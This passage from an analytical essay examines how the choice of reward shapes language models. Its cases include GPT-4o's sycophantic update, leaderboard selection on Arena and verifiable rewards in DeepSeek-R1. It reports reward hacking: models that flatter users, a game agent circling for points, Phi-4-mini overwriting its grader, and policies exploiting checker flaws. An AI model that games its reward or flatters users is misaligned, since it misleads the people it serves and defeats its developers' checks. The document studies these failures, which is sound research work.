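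None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. A few testers had doubts about an update with good numbers. OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test came closest to the illustration. Thumbs ratings counted towards the reward and were also among the test's measures, alongside other signs of what users liked. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, the training rewards flattery and the test then records a success. The offline evaluations, by contrast, failed because they did not cover sycophancy well enough. They could have missed it even if thumbs ratings had never been part of the reward.

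By Sunday, the public's reaction had led OpenAI to add new instructions to the model's system prompt, the text it receives before each conversation. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future.

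In the fuller account, OpenAI promised to change how it approves models. Problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability could block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. OpenAI would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its other evaluations and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would announce even small updates, with their known limitations, because it had expected this one to be too subtle to mention.

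### What has come out since

Later reporting makes the A/B test look less reassuring. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said the chosen version, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

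OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. The reporters also give a simpler explanation than OpenAI did. They say that training had put too much weight on conversations users liked. The two explanations are compatible, since more weight on liked conversations leaves less for everything else.

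Once HH reached everyone, the most vocal users hated it. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Their reaction doesn't prove that the average user had changed their mind, because people who complain in public are not a random sample.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI returned to a March version called GG. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

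GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less likely to validate whatever users said. OpenAI's system card, a published report on the model's testing, lists this drop in sycophancy among the main improvements. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the card's figures. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

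These figures measure flattery directly, not whether users enjoyed it, so they are better evidence than another A/B win would have been. But they come from one company's own tests, and other evidence is less encouraging. Gubailovsky, writing in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of how language models' known weaknesses have changed over time. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but the tendency to agree with users was one of three that had grown.

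Making the model less flattering also put off some users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's correction could look like a mistake if it were judged only by how often users return.

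On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### Choosing a model by the score it will advertise

A developer can also create a shared error after training by testing many versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishing only the best result. The developer is then using the same leaderboard both to choose the model and as evidence that it is good.

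*The Leaderboard Illusion* documents this practice on Arena. It reports 27 private models from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's were all tested in March, just before the release of Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they decided not to release.

The researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, to see how much luck could matter. One got a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

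LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the expected noise. That is correct, since each rating had a margin of roughly 20 points either way. But a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting that noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would come out about 22 points above its true rating by chance.

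The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes its simulation result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated models vary, and that the researchers had chosen this variation arbitrarily. It estimated that a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

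LMArena's argument holds for luck, because a version that was lucky with its first voters is no more likely than any other to be lucky with the next ones. But new votes do not correct for a taste that the old and new voters share. If one of the 27 versions won because it praised people more, it would keep winning. LMArena says that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models, and voting does this to the extent that the version people vote for is the best one.

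They also disagree about whether the testing was fair. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer can submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that in 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they acknowledge in the paper that they have submitted models themselves.

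The researchers asked LMArena to publish every score and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena agreed to a narrower rule. If a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, the chosen model's rating will count as "provisional" until the model receives 2,000 votes after release.

### Training on Arena's own prompts

Companies that run their own models on Arena also receive the prompts that people send to those models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models had together received 8.9%. LMArena objected that open models' true share was 40.9%. Its figure includes models with downloadable weights, even if their training data and code are secret. The paper counts those models separately, at 29.7%, which brings its total for open models to 38.6%, close to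 LMArena's figure.

Past prompts are useful partly because people repeat them. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To test what a developer could gain from Arena data, the researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of that data in the training set. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. The researchers also evaluated each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

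| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers interpret this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. LMArena points out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of questions judged by a language model, so the experiment did not measure any change in human votes. The researchers chose Arena-Hard because its rankings had correlated at 98.6% with Arena's, but that correlation was measured across models trained in many different ways and could be weaker for models trained on Arena's data.

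The comparison with MMLU is also weaker than it looks, because training on real people's questions might make a chatbot better at answering them without teaching it new facts, and a multiple-choice test would not detect that improvement. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data brings large gains on prompts like Arena's. Finding out whether those gains are real would require checking the answers without a preference judge, for example by having specialists look for errors.

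### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The announcement, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, said that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had a rating of 1,417 on Arena. People who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

In a statement on 8 April, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of that version's comparisons and changed its rules. The version's answers in those comparisons were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*.

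The standard version did much worse when Arena added it. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it trailed older rivals, and quotes a post on X that put it in 32nd place. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions and that the one ranked earlier was tuned for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena had not specifically forbidden customised models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name.

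The fall in rank shows how many votes a developer can win by tuning for them, but not how much of that advantage was worthless. Some users may have found the chat version clearer or more pleasant, and the two models could have differed in other ways. Still, anyone who chose the standard Maverick for a job because of the 1,417 relied on another model's score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by such scores.

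### What makes an evaluation independent enough

Any evaluation by people shares some errors with a reward learned from people, so the amount of overlap matters. In the same illustration, suppose that 80% of the variance in E comes from tastes most people share, such as a liking for confidence, and 20% from the quirks of the particular labellers. The true gain in quality is still 0.71.

| How the developer evaluates | Covariance with E | Gain shown |
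|---|---|---|
| With the reward score itself | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| With new raters who have the same common tastes | 0.8 | 1.27 |
| With new raters who have time to correct half of the common error | 0.4 | 0.99 |
| With a method whose errors are unrelated | 0 | 0.71 |

**Different raters** correct only for the original labellers' quirks. InstructGPT's separate test group was a good check for these, but it could not expose a false claim that both groups would miss. It helps more to choose raters who know something the labellers did not, such as the applicant herself.

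Giving raters more time helps if they use it to check responses. The hurried crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study could have caught many of the errors they missed with an hour and the relevant documents, without any change in their tastes. More time would do less to correct a preference for flattery, which people may like just as much on a second reading.

**Experts** were the only check that caught anything before the GPT-4o launch, but they had less influence than the A/B test. A few experts give a noisy result, but the illustration suggests that a small sample can be more useful than a huge one if its errors are unrelated to the reward's. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the company later worked with more than 170 mental health experts on conversations with people in distress, and reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. However,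 language models graded the answers in the addendum's baseline safety evaluations. If a developer uses the same grader in training, even excellent written standards will not make the evaluation independent, because the policy may have learned to exploit that grader's mistakes.

**Later outcomes** should be the best check on whether advice helped, but a later measurement is not necessarily independent. HH did well on daily return despite its flattery. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, and not only whether people had liked an answer in the moment.

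There is little published evidence of this kind. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the result does not establish that heavy use harmed anyone, but it gives developers a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of benefit.

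A developer can also test for shared errors directly. It could take pairs of letters that are identical except that one contains an invented job, then check which letter scores higher on the reward and on the evaluation. If the letter with the invented job scores higher on both, the evaluation cannot be trusted to catch that fault. This method only works for faults that somebody has already thought of, as OpenAI's researchers had with sycophancy before the company made it a launch criterion.

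Such a test also becomes less independent once developers train against it or use it repeatedly to choose between models. *GPT-5s Are Alive* calls the drop in obvious flattery welcome but raises the concern that training against it will produce flattery that users do not recognise. An A/B test and a sycophancy test built from examples of obvious flattery would then both show an improvement.

Georgetown Law (2025) proposes audits, independent evaluation and public disclosure to reduce the risks of sycophancy. Outside auditors have less reason to prefer a flattering result, and they can insist on seeing the scores of versions a company chose not to release. But an auditor who asked users to rate single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down would probably have approved the April update too.

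## Does the choice of reward matter more in chat than in mathematics, code or games?

Shared tastes are less of a problem when a question has a known answer. A program can check a chatbot's claim that 17 × 24 is 408 without asking anyone whether they liked the explanation, but no program can check all of the museum shop letter that way.

In 2023, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that "we don't have a good reward function for chatbots". His textbook now makes the narrower statement that there is no universally good one. Either version suggests that the choice of reward matters more for a chatbot than for a system that solves equations, writes code or plays games. The argument has four premises:

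1. Training raises whatever the reward scores.
2. In some domains, a written check nearly coincides with the goal. A program can tell whether a player has won, an answer matches the key or a proof is valid.
3. For an open-ended chat answer, no such check exists, and the available rewards rank answers differently.
4. Where candidate rewards agree, the choice between them matters little. Where they disagree, it decides what the model becomes.

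The last premise has an exact form. Suppose a developer trains two policies from the same reference model with the same β, one on reward r₁ and the other on r₂. For any two answers A and B, let D be the gap r₁(A) − r₁(B) minus the gap r₂(A) − r₂(B). From the formula for the best policy,

(odds of A over B under r₁) / (odds of A over B under r₂) = exp( D/β )

Two rewards lead to the same best policy if they always give the same gaps between responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, when β is small, a modest difference in those gaps produces a large difference in behaviour.

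For the cover letters, the labellers' reward was 0 for correcting the spelling, 1 for tightening the prose and 2 for inventing a job. A careers adviser who knew the applicant's history might give 0, 1 and −2. At β = 0.5, the best policy invents the job 66% of the time under the labellers' reward and less than 0.1% of the time under the adviser's. For 17 × 24, 408 would get the highest reward whether the reward came from an answer key, a teacher or a crowdworker with a calculator, so a developer could use any of them.

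### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards that a program can compute

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the reward model with a fixed check. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used it to train DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025 that writes out long chains of reasoning before answering. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training.

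DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero from a pretrained model, without fine-tuning it on example answers. For each question, the policy wrote 16 answers. In mathematics, a program compared the final result with the answer key, and in programming it ran the code on a set of tests. The policy also earned a format reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags, but no part of the reward was based on the content of that reasoning.

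The GRPO algorithm then subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers were correct, and all had the right format, each correct answer counted as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58. If all 16 were correct or all were wrong, the accuracy reward provided no signal. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

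Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models in this training because they had seen policies exploit such models in large runs. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, which the fixed checks did not penalise if the final answer was right. For R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, even though this slightly lowered performance. So the choice of reward affects a mathematics model too, in every respect that the answer key does not cover.

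The team did use learned rewards for writing and other general requests. They trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, where an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, chose the better answer. They trained a safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. They used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked over-optimisation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, reports a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, got worse.

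The scores at each stage suggest which training improved what. Language models judge both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which test answers to general requests.

| Version | Training just completed | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with fixed checks only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
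| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with fixed checks and learned rewards | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

Training on reasoning, between Dev1 and Dev2, raised the AIME score by 15 points but barely helped with general requests. The last stage mainly improved the general scores. These results fit the premise that training improves what the reward measures, but the comparison was not controlled, because the data and the rewards changed together. Example answers also mattered, since Dev1, which was trained on them without any reward, had much higher scores on the two general tests than R1-Zero.

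The final jump on Arena-Hard needs extra caution. DeepSeek-V3 used Arena-Hard's own prompt format to choose the better answers for training the helpfulness reward model, so the reward and the benchmark probably share some errors. But people also liked R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model shared first place in Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking a week after its release.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models relied on verifiable rewards by late 2026. Developers have also extended the approach to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where language models check the answers. The label "verifiable" is misleading there, because a language model's verdict can be wrong in many of the same ways as a reward model's score.

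### When a written check misses the goal

In chess, winning is the goal, and a few lines of code can detect it. Many video games also award points along the way, and points can be a poor proxy for the goal. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei of OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players on average. Rewarding only the finishing position would have matched the goal better, but an agent that never reaches the finish would get no reward to learn from.

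As in chat, a good reward can be hard to write in robotics. Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot to lift a Lego brick and stack it on another. One version of their reward measured the height of the brick's underside, so the robot learned to flip the brick over. In *Gathering Human Feedback* (2017), OpenAI described spending two hours writing a reward for a backflip. The simulated robot trained on that reward managed the flip, but less elegantly than the one trained on people's comparisons. People can recognise a good backflip more easily than they can write a reward for one, and RLHF began with tasks like these.

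Tests of code cover only some of the inputs a program might receive. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, in which an automated attacker found incorrect fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The attacker was looking for such fixes, so ordinary training might not find them. In one training study with incomplete tests, the reward rose about eight points more than it should have, but accuracy on separate problems did not change.

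The damage is much greater if the policy can alter the tests. In another study in the review, the small model Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite the program that graded it. It cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. A third team gave eight models the chance to overwrite their tests, and only two learned to do so. The team also tried six models that it had first trained on examples, 1.2% of which included cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps and their real performance collapsed, while the other four cheated little or not at all.

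When answer-matching programs for mathematics make mistakes, they usually reject correct answers. A simple one may mark 0.5 as wrong because the reference answer is written as 1/2. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Programs that check formal proofs are more reliable, but they certify only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, the policy can earn full reward for proving something else.

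### Which errors do the damage

A check can make many mistakes and still be good enough to train on. Suppose it accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, and the mistakes are otherwise random. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong answer earns a, so the advantage of being correct is

1 − a − b

If the check is wrong 40% of the time, correct answers still have an advantage, though only of 0.2. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they reversed 30%.

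Mistakes in the reward are far more harmful when a policy can learn to trigger them. In an arithmetic experiment, a model trained with a correct checker scored 85.6%. When the checker also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", the model scored 0.6%. In another experiment, where a language model was the judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge often accepted as a correct answer.

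Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a checker's mistakes depends less on how often it makes them than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them. This helps explain why learned rewards are risky in chat. Their errors tend to depend on features such as length, confidence and agreement, which a policy can produce in any response.

The choice of reward can also matter a great deal in mathematics, which weakens the contrast with chat. In one study in the review, training with judges that were 81% accurate or less left the model worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Mathematics still differs from chat because an answer key is usually available, and most developers would agree that it is a better choice than a weak judge.

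### Why random rewards sometimes work

Rewarding answers at random sometimes appears to teach a model mathematics, which it should not do if training raises whatever the reward scores. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 from rewarding correct answers. Some rewards that favoured wrong answers also helped. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

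This does not strictly contradict the premise. If a coin toss decides every reward, the average reward stays at one half whatever the policy writes, and training cannot raise it. Accuracy rose anyway, so a model can improve during reinforcement learning without learning anything about correctness from the reward.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so with a 20% limit, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that clipping therefore reinforces what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which works well for it, and random rewards made it do this more often.

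Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a useful signal. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models. They argue that the model's starting accuracy matters most, because a model that is usually right writes fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that misleading rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, even though the model almost never used code in its reasoning. This is another difficulty for an explanation based on code.

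Other researchers suspect that the models had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the unreliable results to the presence of these problems in the pretraining data. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. On a new benchmark that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that misleading rewards lead Qwen to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

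Leaks cannot explain all the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two saved versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more carefully selected material. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained an average of 13.7 percentage points over 16 runs, while the earlier version gained 2.9. Since everything else was the same, the difference must come from what each version had already learned.

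In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run got above 23%. They conclude that random rewards can occasionally reinforce a useful ability that the model has but does not yet use reliably.

The best runs make random rewards look more useful than they are. The average gains were much smaller, and a developer could identify the lucky run only by comparing its answers with the correct answers, which provide the information the random rewards lacked.

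For particular models on an old benchmark, random rewards achieved most of what correct ones did. The choice of reward mattered surprisingly little there, which supports the idea that it matters less in mathematics. But it mattered a great deal for models that gained only from correct rewards. Lambert, who helped with Shao and colleagues' study, noted in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that most papers testing whether verifiable rewards work had used Qwen 2.5 models, which improve most easily. The reliance on Qwen models persists. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used one.

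### What a program can check in a chat answer

A program can check many things in a chat answer. It can count the words in the museum shop letter, confirm that the letter names the museum and look for phrases the applicant asked to avoid. If an answer cites a web page, the program can test whether the link works and whether a quoted sentence appears there. The IF-Eval benchmark uses checks of this kind to test whether answers follow instructions about format. R1-Zero scored 46.6% on it and R1 scored 83.3%.

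A program could even catch the invented gallery job by flagging any employer named in the letter but missing from the applicant's draft. The draft was part of the prompt, so the program would not need the applicant's history. A developer who thinks of this check before training could prevent the fault.

Written checks therefore exist for parts of a chat answer, but none covers a whole answer. Two letters can both be under 300 words, name the museum and list only real employers, yet one can be dull and the other persuasive. A link can work and a quotation can be exact even if the source does not support the claim. Rubrics cover more by dividing quality into separate criteria, but a person or a model still has to judge whether an answer meets them.

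Partial checks can also distort the rest of an answer. A policy rewarded for working citations may add irrelevant ones, and one rewarded for using the applicant's real employers may list all of them. The developer has to decide how much weight to give each check relative to the qualities that no program can measure, and sensible developers could choose different weights.

The second half of the premise, that the available rewards rank answers differently, has better support. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested often disagreed with human raters, and raters often disagree among themselves. But the disagreement is far from total, since almost any plausible reward would rank a relevant answer above an irrelevant one. Lambert also notes that training on preferences alone improves models' mathematics and coding, so learned rewards and answer keys must agree on many answers.

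### How far a reward can move the policy

The KL penalty limits how much the choice of reward can affect the policy. With β = 10 in the letter example, the best policy invents a job 12% of the time under the labellers' reward and 8% under the careers adviser's. A penalty this strong makes the choice of reward almost irrelevant, but training then achieves almost nothing. The tightened letter scores higher than a simple spelling correction under both rewards, yet its share of responses rises only from 30% to about 32%.

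Developers who want large improvements therefore let the policy move further from the original model. Guo and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so no penalty kept the final policy close to the original model.

A small change in a policy can also change its results a lot. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used 120 AIME problems to compare a small Qwen model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The two models' most probable next tokens differed at about 4% of positions in the text. Using the trained model's tokens at those positions and the original model's everywhere else recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gain. Making the original model begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35%.

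If chat works in a similar way, the penalty offers less protection than it appears to. A single invented sentence can make a cover letter dishonest, even if the rest is exactly what the reference model would have written.

The reference model sets a firmer limit, because training can reinforce only answers that the policy sometimes writes. This applies to a clever proof as much as to a witty cover letter, so it does not suggest that the choice of reward matters more in one domain than in the other.

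### Three different claims

People who say that the choice of reward matters more in chat may mean that a good reward is harder to specify there, that errors in the reward are harder to detect, or that the choice affects the outcome more.

There is good evidence that a reward is harder to specify for chat than for mathematics problems with known answers, programming contests or board games. Guo and colleagues had seen fixed checks work well for reasoning, so they had good reason to use one for writing, but they say a dependable reward for writing is difficult to construct. A reward can be just as hard to specify for robotics, or for software development if the goal is code that other people can maintain and not just code that passes tests.

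Shapira and colleagues add that a bias in the reward means something different in mathematics than in chat. If a reward based on a proof checker favours wrong answers, someone has specified the check badly and can fix it. A reward model that favours flattery, however, may be predicting the raters' preferences correctly. The developer then has to decide whether to overrule the raters, a decision that better engineering will not settle.

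The evidence that errors are harder to detect in chat is also fairly strong. A developer who doubts an answer-matching program can check it against a few hundred hand-marked answers or a better program. In chat, the people checking may share the reward's mistakes, as they did before the GPT-4o update. In DeepSeek's run with the helpfulness reward, a drop in Codeforces programming scores exposed the problem. Those scores would not have dropped if the reward had only made cover letters less honest. Still, errors in fixed checks can go unnoticed for a long time. Gupta and Joshi cite work that found mistakes in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark.

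The claim that the choice of reward changes the outcome more in chat has the weakest support. It is plausible if we compare only rewards that a competent developer would seriously consider. In mathematics, most of these would favour the same final answers, while in chat they could produce a blunt, cautious or flattering adviser. The claim is less plausible if we include bad rewards, because some of the most extreme failures on record come from mathematics.

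A direct test would start with one model, choose several reasonable rewards for each domain, train to the same KL divergence from it with each reward, and compare how much the results varied. The researchers would need a common scale for ten points of accuracy on AIME and a loss of honesty in cover letters, and a measure of chat quality that did not share the rewards' errors. Guo and colleagues' results come from a single system, and they did not design their work to test this. Gupta and Joshi largely exclude rewards learned from human preferences, and they compare only the direction of effects because the studies they review differ so much in their models and budgets. We can't tell from either paper how much more the choice matters in chat, if it does.

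In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A shortage of good rewards for open-ended tasks would likely produce such a gap, but it need not be the only cause. Developers can generate mathematics problems in bulk, and a model that can check its own work can try again when it fails. Progress is also easier to measure on tasks with an answer key, so some progress on open-ended tasks may go unnoticed. Open-ended work also often depends on information the model lacks, such as what a job applicant did in her last job, and even a perfect reward would not supply it.

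## Rubrics and written principles as rewards for open-ended answers

A developer without an answer key can still write down what a good answer should contain. A good letter for the museum shop might link the applicant's experience to the job, fit on one page and name no employer she hasn't mentioned. A language model can check each letter against that list and turn the results into a reward, so training depends on stated criteria instead of one overall preference.

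### From general principles to a list for each prompt

Anthropic began with general principles in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to make the rules behind a chatbot's behaviour easier to see, and to change them without collecting new human judgements. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and is trained on the rewritten versions. A model then uses the principles to compare pairs of answers. These comparisons are used to train a preference model, another name for a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

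People supplied the principles but did not label any answers as harmful. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* reports that the resulting model was more helpful and more harmless than one trained with ordinary RLHF.

Anyone can read the principles, but the reward is still a learned score, so it can favour habits that are common in preferred answers but don't make them better. The principles are also too general to list what a letter to a museum shop needs. A rubric can list those requirements because it is written for a single prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word "rubric" comes from education. The most detailed rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

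Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave language models about 40,000 medical and scientific questions with reference answers and had them write a rubric for each question. The rubrics have an average of 7.5 criteria. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric gives five points for the correct formula, five for recommending about 150 milliequivalents and four for explaining why doctors correct only part of the imbalance at first.

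A seven-billion-parameter model then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The team tried adding up the weights of the criteria each answer met, and also tried showing GPT-4o-mini the whole rubric and asking for one mark out of ten. The single mark worked better overall, but it is less transparent because nobody can see how GPT-4o-mini weighed the criteria.

On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of conversations about health, the best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on marks out of ten without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and this test, so its mistakes affected both. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Shared mistakes are much less of a concern there because the test has a fixed answer key.

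One published rubric shows what can go wrong when a model writes the criteria. The question is how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence about boric acid and does not mention them, but the rubric gives four points for explaining how immulcifiers work. A chatbot that said immulcifiers don't exist could lose those points.

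### Checklists of ways to fail

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) based their criteria on bad answers. For each of 130,000 real requests, they collected answers from models of different sizes, then asked a 72-billion-parameter model to list every way an answer could fail and how much each failure mattered. The resulting criteria were more specific than those written from the request alone, and training on them generally worked better.

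The same large model scored two new answers to each request from 0 to 100 on every item. It scored each answer 25 times per item, and the team averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a sentence contains the word "dense", the team averaged the program's result with the model's. They kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item and used them for DPO.

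Grading took nearly four days on eight high-end graphics processors. The table compares the result with those from two other ways of choosing the better answer in each pair. The first three benchmarks test how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two compare the answers that models give to general requests.

| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork reward model | Judge without a checklist | Judge with a checklist |
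|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict scoring | 72.5 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 28.8 | 36.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 51.0 | 54.6 |

Both judge columns used the same 72-billion-parameter model, so the checklist itself seems to have helped. The checklist was the only method the team tried that improved all five scores, though the gain on IFEval was tiny under strict scoring. The reward model did better on both tests of general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The paper's title therefore fairly describes the results for following instructions, but not for general chat.

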